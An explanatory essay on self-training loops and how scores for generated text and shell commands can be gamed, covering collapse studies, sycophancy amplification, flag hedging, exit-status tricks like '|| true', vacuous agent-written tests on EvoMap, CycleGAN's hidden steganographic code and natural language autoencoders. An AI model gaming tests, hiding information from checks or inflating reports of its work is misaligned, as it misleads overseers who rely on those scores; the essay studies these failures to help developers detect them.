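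Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, followed five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters through eleven generations of a slower loop. In each generation, the model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and then trained on all of them. Liu counted 17 features of the language, including discourse markers (words like "however" and "moreover") and hedges (words like "perhaps"). The table gives the change from the first generation to the last in two of the models.

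| Feature | GPT-2, 124 million | Pythia, 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse markers | +126% | +109% |
| Hedges | +44% | +293% |
| Passive voice | −56% | −50% |
| Question marks | −92% | +44% |
| Parentheses | −57% | +723% |

Discourse markers, hedges and parentheses all increased, while question marks fell. Liu attributes the jump in parentheses to the Pythia model falling into the style of a web forum. All 32 prompts were the beginnings of statements, so there were few questions to start with, and Liu treats the 92 percent drop in question marks as an upper bound.

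Meanwhile, GPT-2's perplexity on its own text rose from 41.2 to 44.5 in the first round and then fell to 13.1. The text also became more elaborate by common measures. Average word length grew from 4.9 to 6.2 characters, and sentence structures became deeper. A developer who took low perplexity, long words and complex sentences as signs of quality would have concluded that the model was improving.

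One sentence from the last generation begins with "However" and ends with the worry that "humans can adapt rapidly enough so it can become more dangerous". It is hard to tell what "it" refers to or why adapting would make it more dangerous. This is close to confident gibberish, but it is only one example. Liu measured the form of the texts and did not test whether readers could restate them.

Further training alone does not explain the result, because the features hardly changed when GPT-2 trained on fresh human text for the same number of rounds. When it trained on its own text for five rounds but sampled directly from its probabilities, discourse markers and the other surface features as a group fell by about 11 percent instead of rising. The sampling settings in the main runs, which cut off improbable words and penalised repetition, therefore probably account for much of the growth in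 "however" and "moreover".

Losses on standard benchmarks can be small over a few rounds. In the three-round experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on the length of the opening snippet. The 13-billion-parameter model's average fell slightly more, from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Perplexity on the original corpus was worse by the end in every setting, although the larger model's improved after the first round in one setting. By comparison, one round of training on the corpus that OLMo-2's developers used for a second stage of pretraining raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 and left the larger model's unchanged. The training settings were the same, which suggests that the models' own text caused the losses.

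The generated texts deteriorated faster than the benchmark scores. Nakamura and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether a generated text or a text from the original corpus was better training material. For the smaller model writing without a snippet, GPT-4o preferred the generated text in 10.8 percent of cases after one round and in only 1.4 percent after three. The model's average benchmark score fell by about one point over the same period. Multiple-choice questions are evidently a poor measure of what a model writes without a prompt.

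### Repetition without amplification

Repeated self-training does not inevitably cause a runaway increase in nonsense. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that later analyses attribute the severity of the 2024 collapse result to strong assumptions, and that the effect may be weaker in realistic training.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave each model one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) In each cycle, the current model generated examples, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the initial model on them. A judge model rated the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the rating rose at least 15 points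 above that of the first model with the trait.

When the models learned from free-form documents, amplification occurred in 12 of 270 trials. Fine-tuning on answers to users' questions also produced it only rarely, and small changes removed it. For example, superstitious optimism grew in two settings with 24 initial examples, but with 26 it almost vanished by the sixth cycle. Ten repetitions of one successful run with different random numbers all failed to reproduce the amplification. With more generated data per cycle, the trait usually held steady, in some runs for 20 cycles.

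Roe and colleagues got a different result with direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable and the rejected one less so. The preferred answer always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model. Traits grew reliably under a wide range of settings when each cycle continued from the previous model, but the growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the initial model. Continuing from the previous model was not enough by itself, since ordinary fine-tuning in a similar set-up did not reproduce the effect.

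This fits the distinction between drift and selection fairly well. Copying a model's outputs gives a trait no advantage, so it persists or fades. The preference pairs, like a score, reward whatever distinguishes the current model from the original, and the trait is the most obvious difference. The growth rule would predict amplification here, but not that restarting would remove the amplification. A fresh copy apparently doesn't learn enough in one cycle to show the trait more strongly than its predecessor.

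One of the rare successes of ordinary fine-tuning is a clear case of high-scoring nonsense. By the last cycle of that run, the judge rated the model at roughly the maximum for superstitious optimism, but the model answered requests for advice mostly with strings of lucky emojis. The rating wasn't used in training, so selection by the judge can't explain the result. The judge's separate coherence rating dropped sharply in such runs. Roe and colleagues regard this drop as a natural brake on amplification, since a model that answers in emojis is of little use, but it works only if someone checks coherence. The brake was weaker under continued preference training, because coherence ratings stayed fairly high while sentences became much shorter.

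The experiments used small datasets and traits that the researchers had planted. Nonsense that starts at 1 percent might behave differently from a trait that is prominent from the beginning. Still, the experiments count against the idea that every quirk keeps growing once a model trains on its own text.

### One data point from outside

Jangjoo and colleagues also found that a single outside data point can prevent collapse. ICTP, the physics institute in Trieste where Marsili works, lists the work as a 2026 paper in *Physical Review Letters*, with Di Sarra as an additional author. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* quotes Roudi as saying that one data point stops the models "from generating gibberish". However, these models don't write text, and their collapse means that every sample comes out alike.

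The result applies to exponential families. These are probability distributions of the form

f(s | θ) = exp(θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …) ÷ Z(θ)

where *s* is an outcome, the φs are fixed features of it, the θs are adjustable weights, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Coins, dice and simple models of magnets belong to this class. Jangjoo and colleagues caution that large neural networks have far more parameters relative to their data and operate in a very different regime.

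Every round of retraining also has to include the outside data point. In their simulations of a magnet model, one such point per round was enough to prevent collapse, however much data the model generated for itself. A prior, which is an assumption built into the fitting about which parameter values are plausible, sometimes prevents collapse too. For the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events, the outside data prevented collapse but the prior they tried did not.

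A model that avoids collapse can still be far from the truth. With *m* outside points per round and no prior, the long-run probability of finding the model at the weights θ is proportional to exp(−2m × D), where *D* measures how far the model is from the truth. For a fair coin with one real flip per round, the model never gets stuck on heads or tails, but its estimate of the probability of heads is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With 100 real flips per round, the estimate stays between 0.43 and 0.57 about 95 percent of the time. The formula also covers only drift, because nothing in the loop scores the outputs. A single sensible command per round would do almost nothing against a filter that favours nonsense by a factor of 1.5.

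### Separating drift from selection in an experiment

A developer can separate the two processes by running the same loop with and without the score. For the run without the score, Africa and Mani had each model write one answer per prompt, always choosing the most probable next word, and train on all of the answers. They ran this baseline on four models, with five repetitions for each fault.

The baseline reduced reward hacking by 7.1 percentage points, and most of the methods with scoring or revision also reduced it. Training on the model's own text was evidently enough to weaken this fault. The baseline reduced sycophancy by only 0.7 points, whereas keeping the answer the model was most confident in increased it by 4.2 points, and having the model revise its own draft increased it by 7.8 points. Africa and Mani conclude that scoring and selection drive the increase in sycophancy.

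The comparison is only suggestive. A model that revises a draft writes a new answer instead of selecting from existing ones. The 7.8 points is also the reported average for the main experiment, which included a model that the baseline did not, so the two figures may not cover the same runs. The baseline not only lacks the score but also generates text differently from the confidence method. Each model went through only one round, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effects build up.

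Africa and Mani's theory provides a second test, which needs no training. They proved that picking the highest-scoring candidate makes a fault more common if the share of faulty answers rises with the score, and less common if it falls. A developer can check which case applies by sorting a sample of outputs by score and counting the faults at each level. For most combinations of method and fault, the share of faulty answers varied by less than 10 percentage points across the range of scores, too little to explain the changes they observed after training. They attribute most of those changes to differences between the generated training texts as a whole and the model's usual outputs.

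To separate the effects of drift and selection, a developer could train three copies of one model to write shell commands, using equal amounts of data over several rounds. The first copy would train on commands that people wrote, the second on a random sample of its own commands, and the third on its own highest-scoring commands. If the second copy produced more nonsense than the first, the difference would be due to drift. Any further increase in the third would be due to selection. The second and third copies would have to answer the same requests at the same temperature, so that a difference in sampling isn't mistaken for an effect of the score.

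## Scores based on matching words or running the command

Selection makes nonsense more common only when the nonsense outscores sensible answers. To score a shell command, developers can compare its words with those of a reference command, or run it and check the result. Both methods accept some nonsense and reject some good commands.

### Recall, precision and F1

Suppose a user asks for a detailed list of the files in a folder, newest first, and the reference command is `ls -l -t`. Three common scores treat the flags of a command as a set and count how many the answer shares with the reference:

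- Recall is the share of the reference's flags that appear in the answer.
- Precision is the share of the answer's flags that appear in the reference.
- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The table applies them to two invented answers.

| Answer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ls -l -t -a -r -S -h` | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| `ls -l` | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

The long command is flag spam, with four extra flags, and it lists the smallest file first. The short command leaves out the sort order but is otherwise useful. Recall ranks the long command higher, and F1 reverses the ranking. Under recall, an extra flag never lowers the score and sometimes raises it, so a model that wrote every flag of `ls` would get a perfect score on every request for `ls`.

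F1 penalizes surplus flags, but the penalty for one extra flag is small. If an answer contains all *m* of the reference's flags and *k* surplus ones, its F1 is 2*m*/(2*m* + *k*). The command `ls -l -t -r` lists the oldest file first, yet it scores 0.8, higher than `ls -l`.

F1 can even be higher for a contradictory command than for an honest guess. Suppose the reference has one flag, equally likely to be `-t` or `-S`, and the model can't tell which. Choosing one scores 0.5 on average. Writing `ls -t -S` scores 0.67 every time, because recall is 1 and precision is 0.5. Training on this score would teach the model to write both flags whenever it is unsure.

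Some nonsense has no effect on F1. The command `find . -name "*.txt" -name "*.pdf"` looks for files whose names end in both `.txt` and `.pdf`, so it finds nothing. Compared with the reference `find . -name "*.txt"`, it has an F1 of 1, because both commands contain only the flag `-name`. The command `ls -l -t # resolves recency against the sort horizon` also has an F1 of 1, although its comment, which the shell ignores, is nonsense.

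### The competition's score for commands

The contest described in *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* used a score that penalises surplus flags by design, and Fu and colleagues used it too. Let *P* be the set of flags that the answer gives to a utility and *R* the set in the reference. The flag score is

S = (2 × |P ∩ R| − |P ∪ R|) ÷ max(|P|, |R|)

where |P ∩ R| is the number of flags in both sets and |P ∪ R| the number in at least one. The score for a whole command takes four steps:

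1. Line up the utilities of the answer and the reference in order.
2. Give each position (1 + S)/2 if the utilities match and −1 if they don't.
3. Divide the total by the number of utilities in the longer command, and multiply by the confidence, between 0 and 1, that the model attached to its answer.
4. If there are several reference commands, take the highest result.

At full confidence, the flag spam in the table has a flag score of (4 − 6)/6, or −1/3, and a final score of 0.33. The cautious `ls -l` has a flag score of 0 and a final score of 0.5. When the utility is right, the final score equals precision if the answer includes every reference flag, and recall if it has only reference flags but misses some. In the competition report's example, the reference is `find / -name linux`, and an answer with five extra flags scores 0.1666 because only one of its six flags is in the reference. Its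 F1 score would be 0.29.

The harsher penalty doesn't stop hedging. In the case where the model can't choose between `-t` and `-S`, writing both now scores 0.5. A single guess scores 1 if it is right and −0.5 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.25. Hedging thus doubles the average score, whereas under F1 it raised it by a third. (A single wrong flag is so costly because the flag score can fall to −2. Fu and colleagues give its lower limit as −1, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

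The score underrates correct answers most when they use unexpected flags. For the request to print a folder's disk usage, the earlier example `du -d 0 -h .` does the same job as the reference `du -s .`, but it shares no flags with it and scores −0.25. The invented answer `du -s -a .` scores 0.5, although GNU `du` refuses to run it because `-s` prints only the total and `-a` lists every file. A filter based on this score would keep the contradictory command and discard the correct one. Additional reference commands reduce the problem, and the organisers collected several for most of the requests in one part of their data.

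The score also ignores arguments, because the organisers reasoned that users could fill in file names themselves once they had the right utility and flags. A model can therefore add meaningless words without lowering its score. One contestant's model, a fine-tuned GPT-2, answered a request to change a file's owner with `chown Regex File`, where the last two words are placeholders. It then continued with an unrelated English request about text files. A shell parses all those extra words as arguments, so they do not affect the score.

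Contestants could submit five candidates for each request, and only the best one counted if any scored above zero. This made it useful to submit very different guesses, and the team with the GPT-2 model deliberately picked commands that differed in wording. In the first version of the score, a model could also avoid any negative result by including a candidate with a confidence of 0, which always scores 0. The organisers closed this loophole by averaging the candidates' scores when none is above zero. A self-training loop that scores one answer at a time doesn't allow hedging across candidates, so a model can hedge only inside the command.

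Requiring an output to match the reference exactly would eliminate every kind of nonsense in these examples, but it would also reject every correct answer that the developer hadn't thought of.

### Running the command and checking its exit status

An execution check runs the command instead of comparing its wording. The simplest one keeps a command if its exit status is zero. Fu and colleagues used this check to filter about 1.07 million commands that they had generated from manual pages. They filled in file names and other arguments and ran the commands in a virtual machine, where only 13.3 percent exited with status zero within half a second. They then removed some commands for overrepresented utilities, which left 71,705. A model trained on human-written pairs wrote an English description for each.

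The table shows how such a filter would treat seven invented commands, run in a small folder where the file `notes.txt` doesn't contain the word "budget".

| Command | Exit status | Filter | A reader's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ls --newest` | 2 | Removes it | Invented flag |
| `tar -c -x -f a.tar` | 2 | Removes it | Contradictory |
| `grep budget notes.txt` | 1 | Removes it | Sensible |
| `ls -l -a -R -s -t -S -r` | 0 | Keeps it | Flag spam |
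| `mkdir out; rmdir out` | 0 | Keeps it | Contradictory |
| `echo "Recency resolves before order"` | 0 | Keeps it | Confident gibberish |
| `ls --newest; true` | 0 | Keeps it | Invented flag with the error hidden |

The `grep` command is a good answer to "find the word budget in my notes", but it returns 1 when it finds nothing. The last example passes because the shell reports the status of the final command on the line, here `true`, which does nothing and returns zero.

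Pipes, which feed one command's output into another, can hide errors in the same way. By default, Bash reports only the status of the last command in a pipe, so `find . --newest | sort` returns zero, the code for success, even though `find` rejects the flag. Nearly half of the commands that Fu and colleagues generated contained a pipe, and 16.4 percent of these passed, compared with 10.7 percent of the others. If the virtual machine used Bash's default setting, hidden errors may account for part of the difference.

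Fu and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of mistake, noting that `cd .` succeeds but leaves the user in the same folder, and that a good command can fail because the test machine lacks the right file. Only 22.8 percent of the commands in the older dataset, which people had written for real tasks, passed the same check.

In a self-training loop, such a filter favours commands that can't fail. Suppose `grep budget notes.txt` finds the word in half of the test folders, and the model sometimes writes `grep budget notes.txt || true` instead. The added `|| true` does nothing for the user except hide errors, but it makes the command return zero in every folder. By the growth rule, the second version's share doubles relative to the first's in every round.

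The filtered commands were poor training data for answering real requests. On the human-written test set, a model trained on human-written pairs scored 52.3 percent by the competition's measure, while one trained on the generated pairs scored −13 percent. Adding the generated pairs to the human-written ones lowered the score to 48 percent. Fu and colleagues suspect that unusual flag combinations led to inaccurate descriptions. The mix of utilities also differed between the datasets, so the result doesn't show how many of the commands were nonsense.

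They later had ChatGPT write both the commands and the descriptions, and checked the commands with a parser, which analyses a command's structure without running it. Training on these pairs raised the score on the human-written test set from −13 to about 10 percent. A better source of commands apparently helped more than the stricter filter.

### Tests that pass whatever the code does

Developers can also test what a program accomplishes, as well as whether it runs. These tests are useful only if programs can fail them. *Behind EvoMap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies EvoMap, a network where AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, publish instructions for one another. The network is presented as self-evolving because agents modify and republish solutions. It stores text and doesn't retrain any model, but the tests are supposed to determine which changes are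 kept.

On EvoMap, a "Gene" is a general guide to a type of task, and a "Capsule" is a concrete solution. The Gene lists validation commands, and an agent that changes a solution should keep the change only if all of them pass. However, the agents write these commands themselves. In a snapshot of 799,389 Genes from early 2026, Ye and colleagues found the following:

| Validation commands in the Gene | Share of Genes |
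|---|---|
| None | 66.0% |
| Only commands that always succeed | 18.2% |
| At least some that appear to test something | 15.8% |

The researchers first used text patterns to find commands that succeed regardless of the solution, such as `node -e "console.log('done')"`, which prints a word, or `assert.ok(true)`, which checks that true is true. They found such commands in 16.0 percent of the Genes. They then ran the remaining commands in an isolated container without the Capsule. A real test should fail there because it has nothing to test, but the commands in another 2.2 percent of the Genes passed.

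So more than half of the Genes with validation commands had none that could fail. The abstract of *Behind EvoMap* gives the share of assets with vacuous tests as over 84 percent, but that includes Genes without any tests. The 15.8 percent is an upper limit on the share with real tests, because a command that fails without the Capsule evidently depends on it but might still pass with a bad one.

Ye and colleagues conclude that agents learn to get around the requirement. Agents have an incentive to do so, because they earn credits when the platform promotes their work. But a snapshot can't show whether the credits led agents to write empty tests or whether agents wrote them carelessly from the start.

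EvoMap also gives each item a quality score. Ye and colleagues tested this score by publishing Capsules that contained abstracts of academic papers instead of solutions. They varied only what the publishing agent reported about its work, such as its confidence, the number of lines changed and the length of the summary. A summary gets full marks for length at 200 characters, regardless of its content. With the most favourable reports, these useless Capsules averaged 40.2 points, higher than about 75 percent of all promoted Capsules.

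### How far better execution tests help

For shell commands, better tests would largely solve this problem. Comparing the output of the seven-flag `ls` command with that of `ls -t` would usually expose the wrong order, and checking the folder after running `mkdir out; rmdir out` would show that it contains nothing new.

*NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* warns, however, that comparing commands by their results overestimates accuracy, because different commands can do the same thing in a particular folder. For example, in a folder where newer files are smaller, `ls -t -S -r` gives the same list as `ls -t`. Running both commands in several folders makes such coincidences less likely.

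Correct commands are harder to recognise when their output looks different from the reference command's. Westenfelder and colleagues run the model's command and the reference command in identical containers. They then give a language model the request, both commands and both outputs, and ask it whether the model's command accomplishes the task.

They tested this method on 300 pairs of commands that do the same job and 300 that don't. The table compares it with three alternatives. Precision is the share of pairs judged equivalent that were equivalent, and recall is the share of equivalent pairs that a method recognised.

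| Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition score, with 0.75 as the pass mark | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 reads the commands without running them | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Run both and compare the words in the outputs | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Run both and have GPT-4 compare the outputs | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The competition score recognised only one in five equivalent pairs, so its trouble with `du -d 0 -h .` is typical. Running the commands and having GPT-4 judge the outputs worked much better, missing about 27 of the 300 equivalent pairs and wrongly accepting about three pairs that weren't equivalent.

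The method's near-perfect precision and accuracy of 0.95 don't show how often it would accept flag spam. Westenfelder and colleagues created the pairs that weren't equivalent by shifting one column of their dataset by ten rows, which matched each command with one written for a different request. Such pairs are easy to tell apart, as when one command lists files and the other shows a calendar. The test didn't include near misses such as `ls -l -t` and `ls -l -t -r`, or a good command beside an overloaded version of it.

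GPT-4 is also asked only whether the command accomplishes the task. It could reasonably say yes to a command that prints the right answer along with pages of other output. A command with unnecessary flags that don't change the output would also get full marks.

Bash can express any computation, so no procedure can decide for every pair of commands whether they are equivalent. Commands that use the network or print the time can give different outputs on every run, which is one reason Westenfelder and colleagues use a language model to compare the outputs. The model's judgments also vary, so they recommend several runs. If a request is ambiguous, two commands that do different things can both be reasonable answers.

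Good execution tests also need correct reference commands and working environments, which take a lot of work to produce. Besides the faulty requests, Westenfelder and colleagues found that 67 of the 224 reference commands in the InterCode test set didn't do the task or didn't run. In 32 cases the test environment was wrong, for instance because a file was missing. They also found a bug in the script that resets the containers, which let differences build up between the two file systems. Correcting the set and extending it to 300 requests, each with two reference commands, took over 100 hours, or at least 20 minutes per request.

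Few developers could do this for every request in a self-training loop. The easier alternative is to let the model write the requests, references and tests itself, which can lead to the kind of empty tests that Ye and colleagues found on EvoMap. Prose usually can't be run, so execution tests can't detect confident gibberish in it.

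## Scores based on reconstructing the original

If a text describes something, developers can score it without running it or comparing it with a reference answer. They have a second model rebuild the original from the description and check how close it gets. For a shell command, this round trip has four steps:

1. Take an original *x*, such as the command `ls -t`.
2. Have one model, the describer, write a description *d*, such as "list the files, newest first".
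3. Show only the description to a second model, the reconstructor, and have it produce the original.
4. Compare its answer with the original.

The score is the probability that the reconstructor recovers the original from the description, or p(x | d). Averaged over many originals, the logarithm of this score measures how much information the descriptions preserve. With the best possible reconstructor,

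average log p(x | d) = I(X; D) − H(X)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the original before anyone reads the description, and I(X; D) is the amount of that uncertainty the description removes. If there are four equally likely commands, the uncertainty is 2 bits. A description that fits only one of them removes both bits, so the reconstructor is certain to be right and the score is 1. The description "this is a shell command" removes nothing, which leaves the reconstructor with a one in four chance. H(X) depends only on the originals, so a describer can raise the score only by preserving more information. The formula has no term for whether the original makes sense or whether a person could understand the description.

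### Nonsense that survives the round trip

If the original is nonsense, a description that preserves it exactly gets a perfect score. The table gives invented scores, including two for the contradictory `tar` command.

| Original | Description | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `tar -c -x -f a.tar` | Runs `tar` on `a.tar` with the flags for creating and extracting | 1.0 |
| `tar -c -x -f a.tar` | Fails, because it asks `tar` for two incompatible operations | 0.05 |
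| `grep -w foo bar` | Searches the file `bar` for the word `foo` | 0.5 |

The second description is more useful to a person, but it scores badly because it fits many other faulty commands. Adding the warning to the literal description would not change the describer's score.

The sensible `grep` command scores 0.5 because `cat bar | grep -w foo` fits the description equally well. If a self-training loop kept commands in proportion to the scores in the first and third rows, the share of the contradictory command, `tar -c -x -f a.tar`, would double relative to the `grep` command's in every round. A comparison that accepts equivalent commands would remove the `grep` command's disadvantage, but the `tar` command would still get the full score.

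Checking the originals independently prevents this failure. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) uses round trips to explain certificates, which are records showing whether a system has a certain property. A program can verify each certificate before it is described.

Rodriguez and colleagues define an explanation as faithful if and only if the certificate can be reconstructed from it alone. They measure faithfulness by the share of facts in the reconstructed certificate that are also in the original. They argue that if the describer invents a fact, the reconstructor will put it into the new certificate, and comparison with the original will reveal it.

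By this measure, their system scored 90.0 percent on 420 test certificates, compared with 76.1 percent for the best of 16 pairings of large language models. But the best single method of generating the explanations scored only 61.7 percent. The system made up the difference by choosing among several methods for each certificate, using the same comparison that produced the final score.

The argument about invented facts also assumes that the reconstructor interprets the explanation literally. Suppose the describer always wrote "approved" for "rejected" and vice versa, and the reconstructor learned to swap them back. The reconstructor would then recover every certificate correctly from a false explanation. The round-trip score alone would not prevent such a swap, but Rodriguez and colleagues make it unlikely by having the describer copy names directly from the certificate and by training it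 on readable examples.

### Descriptions in a private code

The swap is a simple private code, in which the description means one thing to a person and another to the reconstructor. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, documented an early example in images. (Steganography means hiding a message in something that looks innocent.)

CycleGAN is a method for translating between two kinds of image. Chu and colleagues used about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps to train one network, *F*, to turn photographs into maps and another, *G*, to turn maps into photographs. Two other networks checked whether the generated images looked like real maps and photographs. The round-trip part of the training penalised the difference between each photograph *x* and its reconstruction, ‖G(F(x)) − x‖, and did the same for maps.

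One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey on the generated map, but the dots reappeared in the reconstructed photograph. The researchers amplified the contrast of the generated maps and found a fine pattern in areas that had looked empty.

They then added noise to the maps. Fine-grained noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed the reconstruction nearly as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, had little effect. *G* was therefore getting most of its information from the hidden pattern, not the visible map.

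Many photographs fit the same map, because a map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. *F* could make exact reconstruction possible only by encoding in the map information that maps normally leave out. *G* adapted as well. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make *G* produce a chosen photograph. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected results from machine learning, presents the case as collusion between networks.

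The networks that checked the images didn't prevent the code because they tested only whether a map looked like a map. When the description is text, a check for fluent English has the same weakness.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a round trip through English. As a language model processes text, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models to translate these numbers into words and back:

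- The activation verbalizer is a copy of the model under study. A fixed prompt asks it to explain an activation, which the program inserts where the numbers for a word would normally go. It then writes four or five short snippets of text.
- The activation reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It receives only the explanation and outputs an activation.

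People can't check directly what an activation represents, so the method has no known correct explanations to compare against. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that an explanation instead counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation.

For an activation *h* and an explanation *z*, the verbalizer's basic reward is the negative squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

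r(h, z) = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

This score is another form of p(x | d). If the reconstructor's errors follow a bell curve of fixed width, log p(h | z) equals a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance, so a smaller distance means a higher probability.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the results as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

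where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the explanation and always returned the average would have an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1. As an invented example, if the average squared error is 0.15 and the activations' average squared distance from h̄ is 0.5, the FVE is 0.7. The systems for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached between 0.6 and 0.8. An FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70 percent of the explanation is true, because the formula compares lists of numbers and not claims.

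In each training step, the verbalizer samples explanations for a batch of activations, and reinforcement learning makes explanations with smaller reconstruction errors more probable. At the same time, supervised training adjusts the reconstructor to predict the activations from the same explanations. The reconstructor therefore adapts to the verbalizer's way of writing, as *G* adapted to the maps from *F*.

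The verbalizer learns from its own samples by reinforcement learning within a single run, rather than through training on successive generations of generated text. The model under study stays fixed, and its activations come mostly from ordinary text. The experiments therefore provide evidence about selection by a score, but little about drift.

### How a warm start and a penalty keep the text readable

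In early experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with plain copies of the model under study. The verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word, and its first explanations were nonsense. Because training rewarded only reconstruction, the FVE went up in some of these runs even as the text degenerated into garble.

They added two safeguards. The first is a warm start, a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote short summaries of what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. The warm start alone brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

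Rodriguez and colleagues also found that a warm start was necessary. Without readable examples, their describer's output was unintelligible, the reconstructor learned nothing useful from it, and training collapsed. A round trip can evidently fail by producing unintelligible text, whether or not the reconstructor can decode it.

The second safeguard is a Kullback–Leibler penalty, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain that it compares the verbalizer's current probabilities for the next token with those it had after the warm start. For a single explanation *z*, the penalty can take this form:

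β × ln(probability of *z* now ÷ probability of *z* after the warm start)

where β sets its strength. If a garbled string has become a million times more probable since the warm start, the penalty is about 13.8β. The string is then worth producing only if it improves the reconstruction by more than that.

Both safeguards preserve the style of the original summaries, but they don't guarantee that new summaries are accurate. The names of two Korean kings may be about equally probable in a summary of a history text, so the penalty is about the same for the right name and the wrong one.

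*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much the content of the explanations depends on the warm start. The warm start for autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, used entirely implausible statements instead of Claude's guesses. After reinforcement learning, the system reconstructed activations nearly as well as one with a normal warm start, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. Explanations can therefore be readable and score well even when almost all of them are wrong.

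The ordinary warm start may also encourage the verbalizer to make up details. Claude's summaries contain names and quotations from the text, some of which the activation may not encode. The verbalizer has only the activation to work from, so it has to guess any that are missing.

### Anthropic's tests of the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by rewriting the explanations and checking whether the reconstructor could still use them. Shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them and translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, and this reduction did not grow during training. They found little evidence of steganography, though they expect enough optimisation would eventually produce it.

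These rewrites can detect a code that depends on word choice or order, but probably not one that depends on false content. If a verbalizer always mentioned a rabbit when the activation was about tax law, a faithful French translation would still mention a rabbit.

Two other rewrites reduced the FVE substantially. One compressed the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent by removing contradictory claims, among other changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reasonably attribute the loss to the information these rewrites remove. But this means a self-contradictory explanation can score higher than a coherent version. A verbalizer that can't determine whether a text is about a king or a minister may score higher by mentioning both, just as a model under F1 scores higher by writing both `-t` and `-S`. Writing quality fell steadily during training.

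The explanations also contained many false claims about the text the model was processing. Most were factual hallucinations rather than confident gibberish. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a rabbit, an explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time to see what the false ones contribute. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking whether an individual claim was true. False claims that fitted the topic mattered more than unrelated ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, an explanation named a source that the passage didn't mention. Such a claim is false, but it still gives the reconstructor the correct subject,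 Korean history.

Claims were true more often when they were about themes rather than details, and when they recurred in the explanations for several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise users to look for themes in the explanations and to confirm findings by other methods.

The researchers followed this advice with the couplet, where the explanations suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit-related words with mouse-related ones, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or a word that rhymes with it. In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model then gave more odd numbers, although the edit didn't add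 any mention of them.

Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal connection between the activation and the output. They object to calling the activation a belief, because the edit would have the same effect if the activation represented the instructions in the prompt or a tendency towards a certain answer. More generally, they argue that reconstruction only tests whether an explanation identifies an activation. An explanation could do this without describing what the activation does, just as a shelf mark identifies a library book without describing its contents.

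The explanations are nevertheless useful in practice. Anthropic's researchers had AI agents investigate a model that they had trained to have a hidden motive. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with the autoencoder discovered the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent for agents without the autoencoder. The low success rate partly reflects how hard the task is, but the difference would be hard to explain if the explanations contained no real information about the model. An explanation can evidently contain invented details and still help an investigator.

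### Details that barely affect the score

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much the score depends on details. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, changed each to a false alternative, such as a different name, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Dingeto called a claim grounded if the change lowered the reconstruction score by more than a set amount.

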